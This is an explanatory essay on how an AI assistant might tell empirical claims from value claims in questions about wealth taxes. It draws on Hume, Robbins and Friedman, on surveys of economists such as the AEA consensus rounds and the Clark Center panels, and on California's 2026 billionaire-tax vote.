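# How AI assistants should separate settled facts from value disputes about wealth and taxes

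## Facts, values and the choices an assistant faces

AI assistants are programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that answer questions in ordinary language. Some of the questions people ask them are distributive, meaning they are about who should have how much income or wealth, or who should bear which taxes. A typical one is "Should the US tax billionaires' wealth?"

American politicians and voters are arguing over that question. Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren have long supported a federal wealth tax. In November 2026, Californians rejected Proposition 40, which would have imposed a one-time 5% state tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion (ABC News, *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires*, 2026). They also passed a measure that makes any such tax much harder to enact (ABC News, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*,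 2026).

### Taking the question apart

An empirical claim is about how the world is or what a policy would cause, and evidence can support or undermine it. A value claim is about what is fair or good, or what ought to be done. The billionaire question contains both, and a person who wants a considered answer has to work through at least four parts.

The concentration of American wealth is an empirical question. In principle, someone could add up what every household owns, subtract what it owes, and calculate the share the richest hold. But Americans don't file a yearly return of everything they own, and many private companies have no market price, so researchers have to estimate.

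How owners would respond to a tax is also an empirical question, but it is harder to settle because it requires a prediction. Before the California vote, the Google co-founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page began cutting ties with the state, while Mark Zuckerberg said he would remain for eight years and arranged for his company, Meta, to help him pay the tax without losing his ownership stake. Three people are too few to estimate what share of billionaires would leave. Even a good estimate for California would not apply directly to the whole country, because a billionaire can leave a state far more easily than the US tax system. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the state tax, saying it would put California at a disadvantage, but supports a national minimum tax.

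How much the tax would raise is an empirical question that depends on the size of the fortunes and how their owners respond. Suppose a state's billionaires own $1 trillion. A 5% tax yields $50 billion if they all stay, and $40 billion if the owners of a fifth of that wealth move away in time to avoid it. The state also loses the income tax that those who left would have paid in later years. That worried Proposition 40's opponents because California's budget relies heavily on income tax from its richest residents. A revenue estimate therefore means little unless readers know whether it accounts for these losses.

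Whether the result would be fair is a question of values. Two readers could agree on every fact about it, including who pays, how much, what the money buys and who moves away, and still disagree about whether it is fair, so more data would not settle the question. One might think it fair because fortunes of that size owe a great deal to luck and to public institutions, while the other might think it unfair because the owners acquired their shares honestly and had already paid the taxes due.

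The user's question involves all of this. "The US should tax billionaires' wealth" is a mixed claim, one whose truth depends on both evidence and a value judgment. The word "should" makes it look like a pure value claim, but most people who say it are also relying on what they expect the tax to do. A section below covers mixed claims.

### Wealth, income and the response to a tax

Wealth, or net worth, is the value of what a person owns at a given moment, minus debts. Income is what a person receives over a period, usually a year. The two can differ greatly. A founder with a $1 million salary and $2 billion of shares that pay no dividends has an income of $1 million. A 5% tax on the founder's wealth would be $100 million, a hundred times the salary. The US income tax generally applies to a rise in the price of shares only when the owner sells them, which is why supporters of wealth taxes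 want to tax the investments themselves as well as the paycheck.

A marginal tax rate is the rate on the next dollar of income. Under a tax of 10% on income up to $50,000 and 30% on anything above, someone who earns $60,000 pays $5,000 plus $3,000. Their average rate is about 13%, but their marginal rate is 30%. Arguments over whether a tax discourages work tend to be about the marginal rate, because it determines what a person keeps from earning a little more, while arguments over who bears the burden tend to be about the average rate.

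Economists usually express the response to a tax as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity, such as reported income, when another changes by one percent. Suppose a group of top earners reports $100 billion of income and pays a flat 50% tax on it, which yields $50 billion. The government raises the rate to 55%. The earners now keep 45 cents of each dollar instead of 50, a fall of 10%. If the elasticity of reported income with respect to the share they keep is 0.3, reported income falls by 3%, to $97 billion, and the tax yields about $53.4 billion. That is more than before, but less than the $55 billion it would yield if reported income stayed the same. If the elasticity is 1, reported income falls to $90 billion and the tax yields $49.5 billion, less than before the increase. So two people who both want more revenue from the rich can disagree about a tax rise only because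 they expect different elasticities.

### "Is" and "ought"

The best-known source for the distinction between empirical and value claims is the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he argued that reason alone does not discover right and wrong. He ended by observing that moralists start with statements joined by "is" and then shift, without notice, to statements joined by "ought". It seemed to him "altogether inconceivable" that anyone could deduce the second kind from the first. Under the dominant twentieth-century interpretation, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, this is a rule of logic that no evaluative conclusion validly follows from purely factual premises. Philosophers who accept the rule, including R. M. Hare, call it Hume's Law.

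The rule applies to tax arguments such as "A very small group holds a very large share of American wealth, so the US should tax that wealth." The conclusion does not follow as stated, but it does if the speaker adds a premise such as "Governments ought to tax away concentrations of wealth that large." Supporters and critics may well disagree about that premise, and people tend to leave it out in everyday argument.

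Scholars disagree about whether Hume meant anything so sweeping. On one reading, he denied only that strict demonstration can reveal good and evil, which leaves room for probable arguments. On another, he meant that people need feelings of approval or disapproval to first acquire moral ideas, but can then reason from facts about effects to moral conclusions, as Hume often did himself. The practical advice for tax questions holds whichever reading is right. A person who rejects the recommendation is often rejecting its unstated premise, and an assistant that states the premise lets both sides see what they are arguing about.

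The rule concerns only which conclusions follow from which premises. It does not establish that value claims merely express feelings, or that nobody can argue well or badly about fairness. Some interpreters attribute a view like that to Hume, while others deny that he held it.

### Robbins and Friedman on what economics can settle

Economists took up the distinction to mark the limits of their own authority. Lionel Robbins (1932) wrote in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* that economics deals with "ascertainable facts" and ethics with "valuations and obligations". One of his targets was an argument for taxing the rich that many English economists of the time accepted. According to this argument, the more a person has of anything, the less they value one more unit of it, so an extra pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. Moving money from rich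 to poor therefore increases total satisfaction, as long as production does not suffer, and economics justifies the transfer.

Robbins thought the argument had two flaws. First, observation can show which of two things one person prefers, but he held that it cannot show that one person gets more satisfaction from an income than someone else does. Economists who make that comparison assume, by convention, that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. Second, even if one grants the convention and transfers do increase total satisfaction, somebody still has to argue that governments ought to increase it. The first objection is more contestable, since hunger looks like at least some evidence that $1,000 matters more to a destitute person than to a billionaire, but the second does not depend on it.

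Robbins also gave a practical reason for keeping the two subjects apart. When people disagree about ends, he wrote, it is a case of "thy blood or mine", or else of live and let live. When they disagree about means, analysis can often help. He imagined a committee made up of Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. It would never agree on the ethics of charging interest, but it might produce at least a majority report on the effects of state regulation of interest rates, perhaps with Lenin dissenting. On this view, someone who regards inequality as an evil in itself makes no economic mistake, but can choose rationally only by knowing what would have to be given up for greater equality. Robbins did not want economists to keep silent about ethics, and he thought that applied work on policy must include value judgments. David Colander argues in *What Was "It"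 that Robbins Was Defining?* that this part of his message has since been lost.

Milton Friedman, in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953, reprinted 1966), drew the same line between positive economics, which concerns what is, and normative economics, which concerns what ought to be. He argued that positive economics is in principle independent of any ethical position, while normative economics depends on positive economics because every recommendation rests on a prediction about consequences. Going well beyond Robbins, he thought that "disinterested citizens" in the Western world of his day, and especially in the United States, disagreed about economic policy mainly because they predicted different consequences. Differences in basic values mattered much less, in his view, and better economics could in principle remove the differences in prediction. In the minimum wage debate, his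 example, both sides wanted everyone to have a living wage. Supporters predicted that a legal minimum would reduce poverty, and opponents predicted that it would put so many people out of work that poverty would grow.

Friedman noted that this judgment was itself an empirical claim, to be accepted or rejected on the evidence. The California vote offers a supporting example of a voter who shared an aim with the tax's supporters but disagreed about whether it would work. Robert Swonger, an auto glass technician, told the Associated Press that he would like billionaires to have less money, but planned to vote against Proposition 40 because he did not believe such a tax would work.

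National polling is harder to interpret. In January 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 62% of Americans thought billionaires' taxes were too low, including 85% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans. It also found that 83% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans thought the federal government should pursue policies to reduce the wealth gap. The parties might differ because of their values, or because Republicans expect such policies to fail or do damage, and the poll cannot separate the two explanations. A later section looks at whether anyone has separated them among economists.

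The minimum wage also shows why separating claims of fact from claims of value isn't enough. Robbins considered it an elementary result of economic theory that a wage held above the market level causes unemployment, and he had little patience with people who denied such results. Two decades later, Friedman described the effect of minimum wages on poverty as a matter of competing predictions. Both men treated the policy's effects as a question of fact, but they differed in how much they considered known. Calling a claim empirical specifies what sort of support it needs, not whether it has enough for an assistant to treat it as settled and state it without attribution. A section below discusses that question.

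### Assert, report, leave open

An assistant can treat each part of a question about the distribution of wealth in one of three ways. It can assert a claim, stating it as true: "In November 2026 California voters rejected a one-time tax on billionaires' wealth." It can report a claim, saying who holds it and why: "Governor Newsom opposes a state wealth tax because he believes it would put California at a disadvantage." Or it can leave the question open, setting out the considerations without choosing between them: "Whether a smaller wealth gap is worth some loss of investment depends on how much you care about equality and how much about growth."

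Leaving a question open takes more work than declining to answer it, because the assistant should explain what the choice depends on. When an assistant reports a well-supported finding as one camp's opinion, alongside the other camp's denial, it creates a false balance by presenting the two positions as equally supported when the evidence favours one. The opposite mistake is to state a value claim as if it were an established fact.

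Newspaper columnists make both mistakes, but their readers can turn to columnists with other habits. A widely used assistant repeats much the same habit in a vast number of conversations, so its errors lean in one direction, while those of many separate writers would partly cancel out. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's audience at 1.2 billion weekly users. The number of distinct people is probably lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) explains that the method used in an earlier study by OpenAI and academic researchers could count a person with several accounts or devices more than once. At the reported figure, if one user in a thousand asked one question about taxes each week, ChatGPT would give 1.2 million answers about taxes a week.

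Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March 2026 survey of 1,000 US adults, found that about 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics. But 23% said they use them to learn about a current issue, and 24% to check something they had seen or heard. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), only 20% of US adults said it is easy to verify whether information from AI is accurate.

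Three norms can help an assistant decide when to assert a claim, when to report others' views and when to leave a question open. Neutrality means not favouring one political position over another. Public reason means basing political claims on grounds that all reasonable citizens could accept. Evidence-following means asserting whatever the evidence supports, whichever side it helps.

Evidence-following, public reason and neutrality lead to the same answer on many questions, but they can conflict when a well-supported finding is awkward for one side. Suppose good studies showed that a federal wealth tax would raise half of what its sponsors promise. Under evidence-following, the assistant should say so plainly. Public reason also permits this, provided the studies use methods that reasonable people on both sides accept. It is less clear what neutrality requires, because that depends on whether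 stating a true and damaging fact counts as favouring the sponsors' opponents.

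## What surveys of economists measure, and where economists agree on inequality and taxes

Two long-running projects try to measure what economists agree on. In one, researchers survey members of the American Economic Association (AEA), the main professional society for economists in the US, about once a decade. In the other, the Clark Center at the University of Chicago polls small panels of prominent economists on current policy questions. Both ask economists to judge short statements, some of which are value claims or mix facts with values, so "most economists agree" can mean that they share a view of the facts, a value judgment, or a combination of the two.

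### The survey of association members

Researchers first sent members of the American Economic Association a list of economic propositions in 1976, and comparable results exist for 1990, 2000, 2011 and 2020. *Consensus among economists 2020* (Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez, 2021) reports the 2020 round, in which members could answer "agree", "agree with proviso" or "disagree" to each of 46 propositions. Of these, 22 had appeared in every round since 1990.

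The AEA emailed the questionnaire to about 8,100 members who had said they were willing to take part in survey research, and 1,770 (nearly 22%) replied. The researchers dropped likely duplicates, people working outside the US and a handful who had answered almost nothing. That left 1,436 responses, compared with roughly 300 to 570 in earlier rounds.

The survey leaves out economists who don't belong to the AEA, members who never volunteered for research, and the 78% who did not reply. About two-thirds of the respondents worked in universities and 79% were men. Of the respondents, 47% called themselves liberal or very liberal, 42% moderate, and 11% conservative or very conservative. These proportions resemble those in a 2018 AEA survey with more than 10,000 respondents, which is mildly reassuring, although the same sort of member may answer every AEA survey. Earlier rounds went out by post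 and did not report respondents' politics, so it is unclear how much of any change between rounds comes from economists changing their minds rather than from different economists replying.

### Turning answers into "consensus"

The researchers' most demanding test uses relative entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are:

relative entropy = −Σ p ln p ÷ ln k

Here p is the share of respondents choosing each answer, and k is the number of possible answers (three). The result is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if respondents split evenly among the three answers. A proposition passes if its result is 0.80 or below.

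Suppose 70% agree, 20% agree with a proviso and 10% disagree. The three terms are 0.250, 0.322 and 0.230, which add up to 0.802. Dividing by ln 3 (1.099) gives 0.73, which is a pass. If the shares are instead 45%, 40% and 15%, the terms add up to 1.010 and the result is 0.92, which is a clear fail.

In another of their tests, the researchers add "agree" and "agree with proviso" together and check whether at least 67% of respondents fall on one side. The 45/40/15 answers pass this test with 85% agreement. The remaining test, a chi-square test, checks whether the answers differ from an even three-way split by more than chance would explain. In a sample this large, a small difference is enough to pass, and 45 of the 46 propositions did.

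A proposition has "strong" consensus if it passes all three tests, "substantial" consensus if it passes two, and "moderate" consensus if it passes only one. In the 2020 sample, the 45/40/15 split would count as substantial consensus even though fewer than half of the respondents agreed without conditions.

Pooling also makes agreement easier to reach than disagreement, because two of the three answers count as agreeing. Economists who ticked boxes at random would produce about 67% "general agreement", right at the threshold. The weakest label, "moderate" consensus, is the most misleading. On whether a minimum wage increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers, 30% agreed, 35% agreed with a proviso and 35% disagreed. The relative entropy rounds to 1, the maximum, but the proposition still rates as "moderate" consensus because it passes the chi-square test. An assistant that repeated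 the label without the percentages would misinform its user.

*Alternative consensus measures*, an online appendix to the survey, describes the thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary (but consistent)" and compares the rounds without them. Across the 37 propositions common to 2011 and 2020, the average share of respondents choosing the most popular answer rose from 51% to 56%, and average relative entropy fell from 0.90 to 0.84. The number of these propositions with "strong" results more than doubled, from 5 to 11, but respondents' answers moved closer together by less than that increase suggests.

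### What members think about inequality and taxes

The table gives the 2020 answers to nine propositions from the survey, with the wording shortened and the percentages rounded. The empirical, value and mixed categories follow the definitions in the previous section.

| Proposition | Kind | Agree | Agree with proviso | Disagree | Relative entropy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US income distribution should be more equal | Value | 65% | 21% | 14% | 0.80 | Strong |
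| Redistribution is a legitimate role for the US government | Value | 64% | 22% | 14% | 0.81 | Substantial |
| The Earned Income Tax Credit should expand | Mixed | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.82 | Substantial |
| The US economy offers sufficient opportunities for social mobility | Mixed | 18% | 30% | 52% | 0.92 | Moderate |
| The distribution of income and wealth has little or no effect on stability and growth | Empirical | 6% | 16% | 78% | 0.60 | Strong |
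| The global economy is the main cause of rising US income inequality | Empirical | 11% | 25% | 64% | 0.79 | Substantial |
| A lower capital gains tax rate would encourage investment and growth | Empirical | 21% | 26% | 54% | 0.92 | Moderate |
| Lower marginal income tax rates increase time spent at work | Empirical | 18% | 34% | 49% | 0.93 | Moderate |
| A minimum wage increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers | Empirical | 30% | 35% | 35% | 1.00 | Moderate |

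Two of the nine are mixed claims. Whether to expand the Earned Income Tax Credit, a tax benefit for low-paid workers, depends on what the expansion would do and on whether the benefits are worth the cost to other taxpayers. The other claim combines an empirical question about how often poor children grow up to be rich with a value judgment about whether that is "sufficient."

In the 1976 and 1990 surveys, economists tended to agree about facts and disagree about values. By 2020 that pattern no longer held for inequality and taxes. The economists surveyed were closer to agreement on the value question of whether incomes should be more equal than on the factual question of whether lower tax rates make people work more.

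The wording may explain part of the spread in answers. A lower marginal rate makes an extra hour of work more rewarding, but it also leaves people better off, so they can afford to work less. An economist who thinks these two effects roughly cancel out will disagree with the proposition. One who thinks the net effect is real but tiny could plausibly give any of the three answers. The spread may therefore exaggerate how much economists disagree about the size of the effect, which is what a policymaker needs to know.

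The consensus labels can also exaggerate small differences. Answers to the two value claims at the top of the table differ by about one percentage point, but one claim has "strong" consensus and the other "substantial". The relative entropy for the claim about a more equal income distribution is 0.802 to three decimals, and it meets the cutoff only because the researchers round to two.

### The Clark Center panels

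The Clark Center, formerly the Initiative on Global Markets (IGM), has panels for the US, Europe and finance. The center's *US Economic Experts Panel* reports that it regularly polls more than 80 economists across the US and European panels. Panelists can strongly agree, agree, say they are uncertain, disagree, strongly disagree or state no opinion, and they can add a short comment. They also rate their confidence in each answer, up to 10. The center publishes every answer under the panelist's name, along with totals weighted by confidence.

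A poll on Senator Warren's wealth tax in April 2019 shows how the weighting works. The Clark Center asked US panelists whether her tax, on households worth $50 million or more, would be much harder to enforce than existing federal taxes. Nine strongly agreed, 21 agreed, four were uncertain and three disagreed. Their confidence scores add up to 69 for strong agreement, 98 for agreement, 19 for uncertainty and 19 for disagreement, a total of 205, so the weighted result is 34%, 48%, 9% and 9%. Emmanuel Saez of Berkeley, whose research Warren's plan drew on, disagreed with a confidence of 10, which is more than half of the 19 points for disagreement. The four panelists who agreed with a confidence of 1 added 4 points in total.

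Weighting made little difference to that result, but it mattered more for another statement in the same poll, that the tax would substantially cut the wealth share of the richest 0.1% over 20 years if the government enforced it successfully. Of the 41 panelists on the center's list, 23 (56%) agreed or strongly agreed. Leaving out the six who gave no answer or no opinion raises the figure to 66%, and then weighting by confidence raises it to about 72%, largely because the nine uncertain panelists had little confidence in their answers. Someone quoting the poll could use any of these figures, so an assistant that gives one should say how it was calculated.

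The 41 panelists on that list taught at nine universities, among them Harvard, MIT, Stanford and Chicago. The panel therefore has no members from most economics departments, and none whose main job is in government or business. According to the Ford School's *Mainstream economists express skepticism about Piketty* (2014), the economist Justin Wolfers called the panel "a useful barometer of the views of mainstream economists" and contrasted those views with those of heterodox schools. The panel's votes are named, unlike the AEA's, so a reader can check whether tax specialists answered differently from the rest.

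Panelists often complain about the questions. In the wealth tax poll, Richard Thaler of Chicago asked what "much" harder meant, and Caroline Hoxby of Stanford called two of the three statements bad questions. Since September 2022, the center has used only two words for the size of an effect. An effect is "substantial" if it is large enough to make a difference that matters for the behavior involved. It is "measurable" if its direction is clear but experts might differ over whether it is substantial. This makes later polls easier to compare, though panelists still have to decide what matters. Earlier polls use a variety of terms, and one economist may call an effect "noticeable" that another would call "negligible".

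### Panel polls on top tax rates and wealth taxes

The Clark Center also asked the US panel about Joe Biden's proposals to raise the top income tax rate from 37% back to 39.6% for incomes over $400,000, and to tax capital gains and dividends at the same rate for people with incomes over $1 million. Weighted by confidence, 78% of the panel agreed that these changes would be unlikely to hurt economic growth noticeably, 13% were uncertain and 9% disagreed.

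That is an empirical claim, and Darrell Duffie of Stanford answered it separately from the value question. Duffie supported the policy "on distributional grounds" but was uncertain about its effect on growth. The poll therefore counts Duffie as uncertain, although a poll about support for the policy would have counted Duffie in favor.

The panel then considered adding an increase in the corporate tax rate from 21% to 28%. On the weighted count, 84% agreed that the whole package would likely bring a meaningful, sustained reduction in the deficit, and only 4% disagreed. This bears indirectly on the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves by stimulating enough activity to keep revenue from falling. If raising these rates would shrink the deficit, cutting them back would presumably enlarge it. Larry Samuelson of Yale said repeated attempts had given strong evidence that lower rates do not bring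 in more revenue. But the panel judged a particular set of rates, and its answers do not rule out that a cut could pay for itself where rates start much higher.

A tax cut can also help growth without paying for itself. The Clark Center later asked about making the 2017 federal tax cuts permanent, with one statement on the deficit and another on growth. Chicago economist Chad Syverson wrote in comments on the center's *Chad Syverson* page that the cuts had not come near to paying for themselves. Syverson found the growth question tough, because the cuts appeared to have encouraged investment but continued large deficits might hold growth back. If asked whether the 2017 cuts "worked", an assistant would need to separate their effect on the deficit from their effect on growth before answering.

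In the weighted vote, 82% of panelists agreed that a wealth tax would be much harder to enforce than existing taxes, and about 72% agreed that it would substantially reduce the share of wealth held by the richest people if the government could enforce it. Several panelists disliked the condition about enforcement. Anil Kashyap of Chicago agreed with the statement but compared the condition to assuming a can opener on a desert island, since countries such as France had given up on wealth taxes. 60% agreed that changes to existing taxes, such as the estate tax, could achieve the same goals equally well, while 27% disagreed.

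The panel did not vote on whether the US should adopt the tax. A supporter could accurately quote the result on wealth shares, and an opponent could do the same with the result on enforcement. An honest summary has to include both results and the condition attached to the one on wealth shares.

### What the Piketty poll tested

Thomas Piketty, a French economist, argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that wealth tends to concentrate when the return on capital, r, exceeds the economy's growth rate, g. If fortunes earn 5% a year while the economy grows by 2%, and their owners reinvest most of the earnings, the fortunes grow faster than everyone else's wages.

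The Clark Center's 2014 poll, *Piketty on Inequality*, asked panelists whether the gap between the after-tax return on capital (r) and the economic growth rate (g) was the most powerful force behind rising US wealth inequality since the 1970s. Equitable Growth's *Department of "Huh?!"* reports that 59% disagreed, 21% strongly disagreed and 18% were uncertain. Only Hilary Hoynes of Berkeley agreed. The subtitle of Chicago Booth's article on the poll, also titled *Piketty on Inequality*, refers to 34 economists who "aren't convinced" and one who is.

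That figure of 34 includes economists who were uncertain. The article justified counting them by saying that their thinking was close to that of the economists who disagreed. Some of their comments fit that description, but Thaler's does not. He complained that the system offered no way to say you were 100% sure you didn't know the answer.

A more serious problem is that Piketty would probably have disagreed with the statement too. Equitable Growth and Bruenig (2014), in *How much do economists understand Piketty?*, both made this point. Piketty attributed the recent rise in American wealth inequality mainly to the growth of very high incomes, with r and g becoming more important later. Saez drew the same distinction between the present and the future in his comment on the poll. The result is decent evidence that the panel rejected one explanation of American wealth inequality since the 1970s,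 but not that economists rejected Piketty's theory. Chicago Booth's article nevertheless concluded that Piketty's argument "likely needs some work".

### Polls that mix facts and values

Some panel statements combine facts and values more tightly. In February 2020 the panel considered whether the growing share of income and wealth held by the richest Americans was a major threat to capitalism. The Clark Center (2022) released the poll two years later. *Inequality*, a web page comparing the panel with a separate group of "PhD respondents", reports that 62% of the panel and 46% of the comparison group agreed. The panelists' comments suggest that they were answering different questions. Maurice Obstfeld called the trend a major threat to democracy, while Robert Shimer thought the danger lay in a perception that the rich play by different rules, rather than in their wealth itself. Angus Deaton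 said he did not really agree but was even more reluctant to disagree.

A change of format can also make an empirical poll measure a mix of factual beliefs and values. In the Clark Center's *Summary Results* (2024), a survey it conducted with the *Wall Street Journal*, 39 respondents said whether they favored or opposed proposals such as raising the corporate tax rate to 28%. As with YouGov's January poll on the wealth gap, the counts for and against cannot separate respondents' predictions from their values.

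A professor at the University of North Carolina ran a similar poll on California's Proposition 40, surveying 105 tax academics. Gioino (2026) describes the results in *About 70% of tax scholars would vote against California's billionaire tax*. Economists and accountants overwhelmingly opposed the measure, while law professors leaned towards it. The overall figure of 70% opposed therefore depends on the mix of disciplines, and a larger share of law professors would have lowered it.

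A month earlier, *Nobel-winning economists tout California's billionaire tax* (Webster, 2026) had reported on prominent supporters of the measure, which aimed to raise $100 billion to offset federal cuts to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. This does not contradict the survey, because a list of supporters shows that some distinguished economists hold a view but does not show how many others could have signed and chose not to. An assistant can report that Nobel laureates backed the tax, but if it stops there, the user will probably get the wrong impression of where most tax economists stood.

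The Clark Center's 2026 polls on taxing the rich kept closer to empirical claims. In one, panelists judged whether an annual surcharge on New York City second homes worth $5 million or more would raise at least $500 million a year, whether it would lead to a substantial exodus of businesses and wealthy people, and whether it would make housing substantially more affordable for ordinary New Yorkers. These questions match the previous section's breakdown of the billionaire tax, except that the poll did not cover fairness.

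### When economists agree on a value claim

The result on whether "the distribution of income in the U.S. should be more equal" is the hardest of these for an assistant to handle. Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez call the proposition normative. In 2000, 40% of respondents agreed, 28% agreed with a proviso and 32% disagreed. By 2020, the figures were 65%, 21% and 14%.

An assistant can state those percentages as fact, provided it says who answered and when, because they report what a group of economists told researchers. It is harder to say whether the economists' agreement gives an assistant any reason to assert the proposition itself.

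Economists know more than most people about what greater equality would cost, and Robbins thought such knowledge essential to a rational choice. If economists with very different moral outlooks studied the consequences and all came to favor more equality, a person who knew less might reasonably give their agreement some weight.

The survey offers limited support for that picture. Agreement extended well beyond liberals, if the respondents who gave their politics were typical. Of the respondents who did so, 47% were liberal or very liberal, while 86% of all respondents agreed with or without a proviso. Even if every liberal agreed, nearly three-quarters of the moderates and conservatives must have agreed too. How many conservatives agreed is less clear, because moderates outnumbered them by almost four to one.

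Respondents who agreed may have had different reasons. In the same survey, 78% rejected the claim that the distribution of income and wealth has little effect on stability and growth, so some may want more equality because they expect it to make the economy work better. That expectation is an empirical claim, which an assistant can examine and, if the evidence is good enough, state as fact. Others may simply think the present gaps are unfair, and training in economics gives them no special authority on that question. The survey did not collect respondents' reasons, so we cannot know how many were in each group.

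The proposition also does not specify how much more equal incomes should be, by what means or at what cost. An economist who wants a slightly larger Earned Income Tax Credit and one who wants to break up every billion-dollar fortune could both agree with it. The questionnaire did not record the conditions that the 21% who added a proviso presumably had in mind. The responses therefore do not show that most economists support a wealth tax. Many of the tax academics who opposed Proposition 40 may well have wanted a more equal distribution but thought the measure was a poor way to get it.

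Economists can agree on a question that divides citizens. YouGov's *Billionaires* (2026), a March survey of 1,097 adult citizens, found that 58% wanted the federal government to pursue policies to reduce the wealth gap and 23% did not. The YouGov and AEA questions differ too much to compare the percentages directly. But if one of the 23% asks an assistant whether incomes should be more equal, the assistant can use the AEA result to report what most of the surveyed economists think. That result does not show that the person is mistaken, since their view may rest on a different idea of fairness rather than an error about how the economy works.

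## Whether economists disagree because of facts or because of values

Friedman thought that people disagreed about economic policy mainly because they expected different consequences. To test this, researchers have to ask the same people about their policy views, predictions and values, then compare how closely the policy views match each of the other two. Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba made this comparison in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* (1998), using a survey of American specialists in labor economics and in public economics, the study of taxes and government spending. The specialists' policy views were usually related to their values, but they also disagreed considerably about the facts.

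### The survey of specialists

In the summer of 1996, Fuchs and colleagues sent questionnaires to specialists at the universities with the 40 leading US economics departments. They received replies from 65 labor economists (39% of those they wrote to) and 69 public economists (66%).

Respondents marked their support for each policy proposal on a line, and the researchers scored each mark from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly favor). Respondents also gave best estimates of economic quantities, such as how much teenage employment would change if the minimum wage rose by 10%. For most of these, they added a 95% confidence interval, a range they thought had a 95% chance of containing the true value.

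Four more questions concerned values. Respondents said whether the federal government should redistribute more or less income than it did, and what it should do if redistribution had no effect on incentives. They also weighed equity against efficiency, and individual against social responsibility. People who leaned left on one question tended to lean left on the others, so the researchers combined the answers into a single score, where a higher number meant more left-leaning values. Among public economists, Democrats averaged 67 out of 100 and Republicans 28.

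The specialists disagreed widely about policy. At least 75% of them took the same side on only one of the 13 proposals, a 25-cent rise in the gasoline tax. Their answers on a typical proposal were about as spread out as if they had marked the line at random.

### One tax proposal in detail

The payroll tax that funds Social Security pensions applies only to wages up to a cap. If the cap is $60,000, someone who earns $200,000 pays the same tax as someone who earns $60,000. One proposal in the survey was to remove the cap and cut the rate to keep total revenue the same, which would have shifted the tax towards high earners. Public economists split over it. Their average support was 51, but a quarter of them marked 20 or less and a quarter marked 81 or more.

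The most relevant estimate in the survey was the elasticity of labor supply, which measures how strongly people's work responds to their pay. If high earners would work much less once the tax reached all their wages, removing the cap has a larger economic cost. The researchers fitted this equation:

support = b₀ + b₁ × value score + b₂ × elasticity + error

Among public economists, the value score alone accounted for 36% of the variation in support, and the elasticity alone accounted for 3%. A model using both still accounted for 36%.

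Each extra point on the value score went with about one extra point of support, so the equation puts the average Democrat about 40 points above the average Republican. Two public economists whose elasticities differed by 0.2, a fairly large gap for this survey, would be only about five points apart in support. If they also had the same value score, they would be less than one point apart.

The result was quite different for labor economists considering the same proposal. Values alone accounted for 6% of the variation in their support, elasticities for men and women for 7%, and the two together for 13%. Factors the researchers did not measure accounted for the rest. The table shows how much the balance varied across proposals.

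| Proposal | Respondents | Values alone | Estimates alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the payroll tax cap | Public economists | 36% | 3% | 36% |
| Remove the payroll tax cap | Labor economists | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Raise welfare payments, funded by higher income tax rates | Public economists | 46% | 12% | 49% |
| Raise the minimum wage | Labor economists | 51% | 3% | 51% |
| Replace income and estate taxes with a value-added tax | Public economists | 8% | 12% | 16% |
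| Expand tax-favored retirement accounts | Public economists | 19% | 18% | 31% |
| Shift school funding from local areas to states | Public economists | 11% | 24% | 27% |

Labor economists' forecasts of teenage job losses accounted for almost none of their disagreement about the minimum wage. This is a problem for Friedman, who had used that policy as his example of a dispute about predictions. Fuchs and colleagues note that another survey, by Robert Whaples, found less support for a higher minimum wage among labor economists who expected larger job losses, but Whaples did not take their values into account.

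School funding fits Friedman's view better, since support depended more on whether respondents thought state funding would raise test scores. The value-added tax seems to fit it too, but that equation used seven estimates for only 68 people. Seven irrelevant numbers would account for about a tenth of the variation by chance, so the 12% these estimates accounted for is weak evidence.

Across all the proposals, the median correlation between economists' values and their policy views was 0.53 for labor economists and 0.35 for public economists. The median correlation between their estimates and their policy views was 0.18 for labor economists and 0.13 for public economists, and it was hardly higher when the researchers kept only the estimates that economic theory links to the policy.

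### Disagreement about the numbers

The same respondents also gave very different estimates of the facts, so an assistant would be wrong to tell a user that economists disagree only about values. The middle half of the answers ranged from 20% to 65% on how much of the corporate income tax falls on owners of capital, and from 20% to 50% on the share of household wealth held by the richest 1%, which a recent estimate put at 28.6%. The researchers had expected the wealth question to be straightforward, but they later learned that respondents could reasonably differ over whether to count pensions and Social Security.

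The low correlations may also understate how much facts matter. Respondents could interpret the same question about an elasticity differently, which Fuchs and colleagues warned could weaken the measured link between estimates and policy views. One elasticity also does not cover everything a person might want to know about a payroll tax.

Answers to the value questions also partly reflect beliefs about facts. When the researchers told public economists to assume that redistribution would have no effect on incentives, average support for more of it rose from 53 to 71. Many respondents must therefore have allowed for its economic cost when they answered the first version. Fuchs and colleagues were not persuaded by the objection that their value questions really measured general opinions about policy, partly because answers to those questions correlated much more strongly with one another than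 answers to the policy questions did. But a general opinion about redistribution would produce that pattern too, and they admitted they could not think of a good test of the objection.

In one small experiment, half of the labor economists' questionnaires put the estimates before the policy proposals. Respondents who received that version were less likely to support higher welfare payments. Thinking about the numbers first may have changed their minds, but the order made no clear difference to the other five proposals, so this could also be a chance result.

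### Intervals that were too narrow

The specialists were also too sure of their estimates. Nobody knows the true values, so the researchers checked how often the specialists' 95% confidence intervals contained the average of everyone's best estimates. If that average is close to the truth, only slightly more than 5% of the intervals should miss it. On the typical question, 41% of labor economists' intervals and 34% of public economists' intervals missed it.

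The average could itself be wrong, so the researchers also looked for the number that fell inside the most intervals. On the typical question, 21% of the intervals missed even that number, so at least a fifth must have missed the true value, whatever it was.

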